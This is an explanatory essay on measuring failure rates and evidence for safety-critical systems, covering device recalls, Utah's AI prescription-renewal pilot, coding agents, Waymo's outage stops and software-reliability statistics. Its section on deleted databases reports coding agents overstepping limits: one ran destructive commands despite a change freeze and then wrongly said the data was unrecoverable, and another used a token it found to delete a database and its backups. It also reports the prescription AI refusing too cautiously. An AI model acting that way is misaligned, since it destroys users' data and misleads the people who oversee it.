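Insulin pumps now adjust doses automatically from a glucose sensor, and many connect to a phone. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that could repeatedly crash and restart. The restarts made the pump communicate with the phone more often, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The recall covered 85,863 devices. By mid-April, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no reports of deaths. An analyst who examined only the pump's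 parts would have missed the fault, which one app update had put on thousands of phones.

A low hourly rate of harm can still be serious. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give false low readings, which can lead a patient to skip insulin or eat too much sugar. It had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries. Abbott estimated that about half the US sensors had expired or been used. If patients wore 1.5 million of them for two weeks each, the US reports work out to roughly one severe event per 9 million hours of wear. The true rate may be higher because patients don't report every injury. The faulty sensors must also have been much more dangerous than this average.

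### Reports, trends and recalls

Both US and EU law require device makers to report individual events, however low the calculated rate. The reporting deadlines start when the maker becomes aware of the event.

| Event | EU deadline | US deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | 30 days |
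| Other serious injury | 15 days | 30 days |
| Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure if it happened again | 15 days | 30 days |

The last row covers precursors, which are events that caused no serious harm but show how it could occur. US hospitals must separately report deaths within 10 working days.

EU law also requires trend reports for less serious incidents and expected side effects. Before selling a device, the maker has to record how often it expects these events and how it will detect a change. It must tell regulators about any statistically significant increase that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The maker's forecast therefore becomes a limit that regulators can hold it to. A maker that forecasts too many incidents can have more of them before it has to report an increase.

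A recall can mean a repair, a software update or a warning, and patients may keep the device. The FDA puts a recall in Class I, as it did with the Tandem app, if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm. Class II is for temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III is for products unlikely to cause any harm. None of the classes has a numerical threshold.

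### Devices that use AI

The FDA has no standard error limit for devices that use AI, so the maker proposes one for each use. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker tested it on 900 patients and had to show that it caught more than 85% of those with the disease and cleared more than 82.5% of those without it. It caught 87% and cleared 91%.

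The program missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, that is about 13 missed cases per 1,000 patients. This rate is defensible because many people with diabetes never get the eye examination and because patients return for later tests, but it would be hard to defend if the program replaced a specialist.

Makers often want to retrain such a program after approval. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the risks they could introduce. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application.

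A fixed pass mark in such a plan can let a device get worse over several updates. Suppose an eye-screening program catches 87% of cases, and each new version only has to catch 85%. A series of updates could lower the rate to 85% with every version passing, and the program would then miss about 15% more cases than the original did. The maker can prevent this by comparing each update with the original version as well as with the minimum.

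The EU's AI Act also lets makers set their own limits. It requires medical AI that needs outside assessment to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare. These requirements had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI service from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions with less and less human review. State and federal law ordinarily don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since January 2026, patients have been able to pay $4 to renew any of about 190 drugs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

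The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, then approves a renewal of up to 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but it can renew blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding if a patient's condition has changed.

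The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review by doctors. Doctors review every decision before the prescription goes out for the first 250 patients, and after it goes out for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

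The agreement sets no error limit. It lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Doctronic must report any harm to patients that it learns of, but the agreement doesn't state how much harm would end the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter approach, in which a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before it moves to lighter review.

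The state has since tightened one condition by requiring doctors to review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of vitamins and allergy pills could have counted toward unsupervised renewal of blood thinners. The drug list has at least nine categories, so if those are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

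In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because doctors were still checking every renewal. It said the state could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks have no numbers, so it is hard to judge whether Doctronic has missed them.

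Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor would question about 65 and both doctors about 22. Doctors would consider about 87 of the 280 refusals too cautious.

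The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second doctor could change a disagreement to an agreement, but nobody describes a similar check on renewals that the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. Utah has started an independent evaluation, and the state's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Full agreement is therefore an unrealistic target, though two doctors can also make the same mistake.

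Agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't measure harm either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. But doctors checked every prescription renewal in that phase, so these results reflect the combined performance of the AI and the doctors.

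The sample is also small. Between January and September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no serious harm in 600 renewals. An hourly rate would add little, because the AI decides in minutes and a wrong renewal can harm the patient over the next three months.

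Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. This would reduce unnecessary refusals, but the system would probably also approve renewals for some patients who needed a doctor. The company describes checking 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Utah approved three more health pilots that month. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

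## Which failures can be forgiven and which cannot

A forgiving failure is one that people can notice and correct before it does serious or lasting harm, such as an AI's mistaken prescription renewal that a doctor catches before the patient takes the pills. If nobody reviews the renewal and the drug is a blood thinner, the same mistake can be catastrophic, causing grave, irreversible harm, even though the AI's error rate is the same.

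Five properties decide whether a failure can be forgiven, and an assessor can test each of them. The assessor can check whether people notice a failure by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Whether they have time to act depends on how the delay before harm begins compares with the time a correction takes. The assessor can test whether they can undo the harm by having them rehearse it, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work. The assessor also has to estimate how many people one failure can reach, and look for triggers that could strike many units at once, such as a shared update or a citywide power cut.

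### When the checker stops checking

If a coding agent proposes one destructive command in every 10,000, and a programmer who reads each command catches 99% of the destructive ones, one command in a million does damage. If the programmer starts approving commands without reading them, the rate rises a hundredfold to one in 10,000, even though the agent has not changed.

At 200 commands a day, the programmer sees a destructive one about every 50 days. All the others are fine, so it is easy to relax. The danger doesn't show up in the accident record, because there are no accidents as long as the programmer catches the destructive commands.

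Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching. Watching works well when an agent spends half an hour building the wrong thing, but it doesn't protect against a command that takes effect in seconds.

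### Low-stakes settings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Each failure in such a setting can be forgiven, because all that matters is the system's average performance over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A service that recommends songs is a good example, because a bad song wastes a few seconds of the listener's time and the developers can learn from the skip.

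Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, where T is the number of decisions, so it halves each time T quadruples. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simple learning problems. The proofs don't cover neural networks, which Christiano nevertheless expects to behave similarly.

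The product ρk is the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, and the bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. A song service that makes a million recommendations a day and retrains weekly has a k of 7 million. If each bad song causes a cent's worth of annoyance, ρk is $70,000. If the service doubles its users, k doubles too, even though retraining still takes a week, so growth alone can move a service out of the low-stakes setting.

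Christiano leaves out catastrophes to isolate the problem of giving an AI system a good objective. His definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. It also depends on someone being able to tell good decisions from bad ones. If an insurer's model wrongly rejected small claims from customers who seldom appeal, the developers would retrain it on records that show no mistakes, and the errors would continue. Christiano accepts that things could go very wrong in this way, through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

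### One accident with a hundred deaths

Safety regulators often treat one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. They compare such risks with a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. Here are some points on the curves of two invented chemical plants:

| Plant | Accidents killing 1 or more | Accidents killing 50 or more | Average deaths a year |
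|---|---|---|---|
| A: one death every 25 years | 1 in 25 a year | none | 0.04 |
| B: 100 deaths every 2,500 years | 1 in 2,500 a year | 1 in 2,500 a year | 0.04 |

If each plant has 1,000 neighbors who share the risk equally, every neighbor's chance of being killed is 1 in 25,000 a year at either plant. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, so both plants are within it. But HSE also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Plant B exceeds that second limit, which doesn't apply to plant A.

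HSE based the limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be barely tolerable. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

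There are practical reasons to give large accidents extra weight. A hundred casualties at once can overwhelm a hospital that could have treated them one at a time, and a disaster can destroy a community or public trust in an industry. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic question the common view that people's stronger reaction to such events is merely a bias. They compare how many people a population loses over time when deaths happen all at once and when they are spread out.

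The main objection is that each death should count equally, however many people die in the same accident. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limits drawn on FN-curves are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They propose that regulators minimize average harm instead. In a hypothetical example, a plant has an accident that kills 50 people once every 4,000 years, which is more often than HSE allows. A change to the plant cuts this to once every 6,000 years but causes one additional death every 200 years. The plant now meets the limit for 50-death accidents, but its average number of deaths per year has risen by about 7%.

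Regulators also cannot simply appeal to public opinion. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed studies of how people judge catastrophic risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

Even a regulator who counts every death equally has a reason to be stricter about failures that harm many people at once, because when deaths happen one at a time, someone can act after the first few and prevent the rest. If a chatbot's bad advice would kill a hundred people one by one, and the company withdraws the chatbot after the fifth death, the other 95 live. The company couldn't save them if the error reached all hundred on the same afternoon.

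### A wrong answer has many possible effects

If a chatbot wrongly told 10,000 people that ibuprofen is safe with whatever else they take, perhaps 9,900 would come to no harm, because they ignore the advice or take nothing that interacts with ibuprofen. Ninety would have minor bleeding, nine would go to hospital and one would die. These numbers are invented, but any wrong answer that reaches many people will affect some more seriously than others.

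The same error about painkillers can cause anything from no harm to a death, so it is better to calculate a separate rate for each level of harm, much as the maker of an infusion pump does. Grading the error only by its typical outcome would class it as harmless, and grading it only by its worst would class every instance as fatal. If one answer in 1,000 to such questions is wrong in this way, then about one answer in a million puts someone in hospital and one in 10 million causes a death.

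The distribution also depends on the user. A pharmacist would notice the mistake at once, while a patient on blood thinners might not. If a hospital put the same chatbot on its website for heart patients, the rate of wrong answers could stay the same while the rate of deaths rose tenfold. The company often can't tell what kind of user is asking, and seldom learns what the user did next.

### The deleted databases

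In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty.

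An agent's report on its own failure is an unreliable guide to whether the damage is permanent. Lemkin had no time to stop the deletion, so the outcome depended on whether he could reverse it. The agent wrongly told him he couldn't. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself and regretted relying on the agent's word. If he had kept believing it, he might have lost the data for good even though a usable copy existed.

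The agent could do this much damage because the app used one database for both testing and real customers. Replit now keeps separate databases for each, and the agent's sessions connect to the test one. This makes most of the agent's bad commands far less serious, though it doesn't make them less frequent.

Backups helped less in a similar case in April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, together with the backups stored alongside it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, from Railway, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo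 a deletion made through the website, but no time to undo one made by a program that sent the command directly.

The PocketOS backups had a single point of failure, like the airliner channels that drew power through one connector. The backups would have helped if a disk had failed, but a single command could delete them along with the original data. Railway also keeps copies at another site, and it recovered the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

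Anthropic has estimated how often AI agents take irreversible actions. It used its Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

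Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call, assuming they occur independently. Most of these do no harm, such as sending a correct email. The classification also looked at each call alone, so it would miss a series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

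Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually test a change and restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible calls could rise as agents take on more work in finance or medicine.

### The stopped cars in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

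In a filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 PM, when requests for the check began to far exceed their usual volume. Some cars then sat at dark intersections waiting for replies, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

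Delays grow quickly once requests for remote help exceed the workers' capacity. If remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and 20 arrive, nobody waits long. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 20 minutes 400 cars are waiting and the newest will wait ten minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has per car. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

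Stopping to wait for help is normally a forgivable failure for a self-driving car. In San Francisco the stops did harm because so many cars stopped at once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. The emergency hotline was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold.

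If the same 1,593 stops had been spread over several months and the whole city, hardly anyone would have noticed. A limit on stops per car per hour can't distinguish the two cases. A regulator would also need a limit on how many cars may be stuck in one area at once, or a test of how the remote workers cope when the whole fleet requests help at once. Waymo has since set up an alert for surges in requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can also now notify all its cars of an outage, so that they can cross dark intersections without requesting help.

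### A severity table for AI services

The table below is an illustration that no regulator has adopted. It uses the names of aviation's severity classes but counts a single death as catastrophic, while aviation's definition requires at least two. One kind of failure, such as the ibuprofen example, can belong in several rows, with a separate rate for each. If one trigger can affect many users at once, the assessor should grade the combined effect.

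The assessor should also grade each failure twice, first with its safeguards working and then without them. The Replit deletion was major with Lemkin's backup in place and could have been hazardous without it. When the two grades differ like this, the safeguard needs its own regular tests.

| Class | Can people correct it in time? | Harm that remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Yes, at a glance | None | A chatbot gives the wrong year for a film |
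| Minor | Yes, with some work | Lost time or a little money | An agent breaks the test copy of a program |
| Major | Only after the harm has begun | Costly disruption that ends within days | An agent deletes a company's live database, and staff restore it |
| Hazardous | Too late for some of those affected | Serious injury, or permanent loss of something people rely on | An agent deletes the only copy of a clinic's patient records |
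| Catastrophic | No | Death, or other grave and permanent harm | A faulty update gives thousands of users the same lethal dosing advice |

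## How much evidence a low failure rate requires

The rarer a failure, the longer a tester has to wait to learn how rare it is. Suppose a machine runs for T hours without failing. Under the constant-rate model, a machine with failure rate λ has a chance of exp(−λT) of managing this. The chance drops to 5% when

λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

A machine with a failure rate above 3/T per hour would complete a T-hour test without a failure less than 5% of the time. T hours without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/T per hour, a result known as the rule of three.

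| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Even if no jet airliner had ever suffered a catastrophic system failure, the 1.97 billion flight hours in Boeing's record would be too few to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

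The 95% confidence level is the chance that the test rejects a machine that fails at just over the permitted rate, not the chance that a machine that passes meets the limit. Suppose regulators test 100 designs, of which 10 are nearly perfect and 90 fail at just over the permitted rate. The 10 good designs pass, but so do about 5% of the others, or four or five designs. Nearly a third of the designs that pass therefore exceed the permitted rate.

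The test hours also have to resemble real use. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking, uses the same formula for the distance a car must drive without a hazardous event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the formula is valid only if the test covers the relevant hazardous situations, including unknown ones. Even with varied routes, testers can hardly prove that they have covered situations nobody has thought of.

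### When something fails or changes

A system that fails once during the test can still be shown to have a low failure rate, but the test must run longer. The chance of at most one failure is exp(−λT)(1 + λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 4.74. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour then takes 47 million hours instead of 30 million. With two failures, it takes 63 million.

The tester should decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose the plan is to stop at 30 million hours if there have been no failures, but to continue to 47 million if there has been one. A machine whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

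A software update can add more testing time than a failure does. The hours before the update tested a different program, so after an update at 20 million hours without a failure, a strict tester starts again and runs 30 million more. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the old hours can't simply carry over. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could make the program.

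Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate a fleet can demonstrate. If 1,000 units run nonstop and the maker updates them monthly, each version accumulates about 730,000 hours. That supports a rate no lower than 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many years the fleet operates.

### The limits of software testing

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure.

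Engineers can instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with records from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

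Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

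They also worked out what a clean test should lead someone to expect. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is only a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a 50% chance of a billion more.

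The problem is less severe for programs that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a day would take about 16 months to test to the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. One response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred analysts from ever assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs other safeguards too.

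### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, contains the best-known calculation for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

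Testing for less severe outcomes takes much less driving. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for that comparison. But if the cars kill people at about the human rate, measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

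In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "silly" because real fleets can be far larger. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months.

Jones is right about the years, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a maker could show before release, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already a commercial service. Passengers and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, about 30 people would die in those 275 million miles.

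The calculation also assumes that the cars and roads never change. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, accepts that this is normally false but defends the calculation as a best case. If a maker has too little evidence even when every mile is counted, its claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Long service and slow change

Airliners have become extremely safe even though nobody could have tested them long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that the industry learned how to make airliners reliable by operating them. Manufacturers change designs slowly, so most of a new airliner resembles aircraft that have already flown for many millions of hours. Investigators study accidents and near misses, and engineers correct faults that no test or calculation had revealed.

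Downer argues that the certification calculations did not produce this reliability and could not have demonstrated it. Nuclear reactors have far fewer operating hours and more varied designs, so a similar calculation for a reactor deserves much less trust.

Littlewood and Strigini had made a related argument for improving products in small steps, with each version in service long enough to build a convincing record. They doubted this would work as well for software. In some large systems, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as better.

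Defenders of certification can reply that they rely on fault trees, which combine the measured failure rates of parts, and on a strict development process to keep dangerous faults out of the software, rather than on a billion-hour test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, but deny that it is evidence for any particular failure rate.

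The strength of a process as evidence of perfection also depends on its record. If a method has produced eight ultra-reliable programs out of eight, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the 1993 paper puts the chance that the ninth will also be ultra-reliable at 9 in 10. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still weren't collecting such records, including how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

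The defenders' reply is strongest for hardware, because engineers can measure the parts. Downer has the better argument for software, where the main reason to believe that a process removes dangerous faults is that its earlier products performed well in service.

### Simulation and replay

Most hours on the road are uneventful, so engineers use simulation to test rare situations more often. They estimate how often each situation occurs per hour (f), multiply by the chance that the car fails in it (p), and add the results:

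λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 hours of driving. To keep failures in this situation to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the car must fail in no more than one such encounter in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure. On the road, the same number of encounters would take 30 million hours of driving.

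The calculated failure rate depends on the engineers' estimates of how often each situation occurs. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as estimated, the actual failure rate from that situation is ten times as high as calculated. The simulated pedestrians must also move like real ones and look like them to the car's sensors. The calculated rate leaves out any situation missing from the list, however dangerous it is. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that engineers still lack a sound statistical basis for deciding when to stop such tests and how much risk remains. It also finds that neither simulated scenarios nor road miles are always the better test.

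Engineers can also replay recorded drives through new software. The sensor data are real, but the other drivers behave as they did the first time, so if the new software brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind doesn't react.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a safety monitor that can overrule the driving software. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the recording can't show whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Engineers have to simulate that, so the answer depends on their model of the other road users.

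Incomplete records also make failure rates harder to assess. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with four errors: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to interpret such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

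### Splitting the rate between safeguards

A maker can also divide the failure rate between two safeguards, as aviation does with two channels. Suppose a driving program proposes a dangerous maneuver once in 1,000 hours, and a separate checker fails to block one in 10,000 of them. Dangerous maneuvers then get through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The tester can demonstrate the driving program's rate in 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal. The checker's rate is harder to demonstrate, because the checker has to block 30,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. At one proposal per 1,000 hours, that many would take 30 million hours to occur naturally, which is as long as a test of the whole system would take. Testing the two parts separately saves time only if the tester can stage dangerous proposals that closely resemble real ones.

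Multiplying the rates also assumes that the checker is as reliable on the driving program's mistakes as on anything else. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one in a million. But suppose all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails one time in ten. They then fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

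That is a hundred times as often, even though neither program influences the other. A camera and a laser sensor that both work poorly in fog would have the same problem.

Butler and Finelli report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that using several versions brings some gain in reliability over using one.

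A reasonable amount of testing may not reveal that software versions fail together more often than they would by chance. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions vote on each action, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of testing would probably still show none. A tester who assumed independence would then report a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

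### Counting what engineers already know

Makers analyze and simulate a car before they road-test it. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine this earlier evidence with the test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. When a test produces few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and an assessor can seldom justify a full set of them.

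*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less input from the assessor. The assessor might state only a 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal and a lower limit on the failure rate any real car could achieve. The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that fits those statements and gives the least favorable answer.

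Let ε be the design goal, p the limit the maker wants to demonstrate, and θ the confidence before testing that the car meets the goal. After a clean test, the least favorable case is that the car's rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

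n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. They give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Confidence before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the claim needs almost exactly as much driving as Kalra and Paddock calculated, while one who starts at 95% needs none. In the second case, the claim depends entirely on the reasons for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that engineers can verify thoroughly, and on how often similar systems have proved free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini found that kind of record missing.

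After one death, a maker that started out 90% confident that its car met its goal would need 3.88 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile with this method. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The method requires more miles because, in the least favorable case, a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

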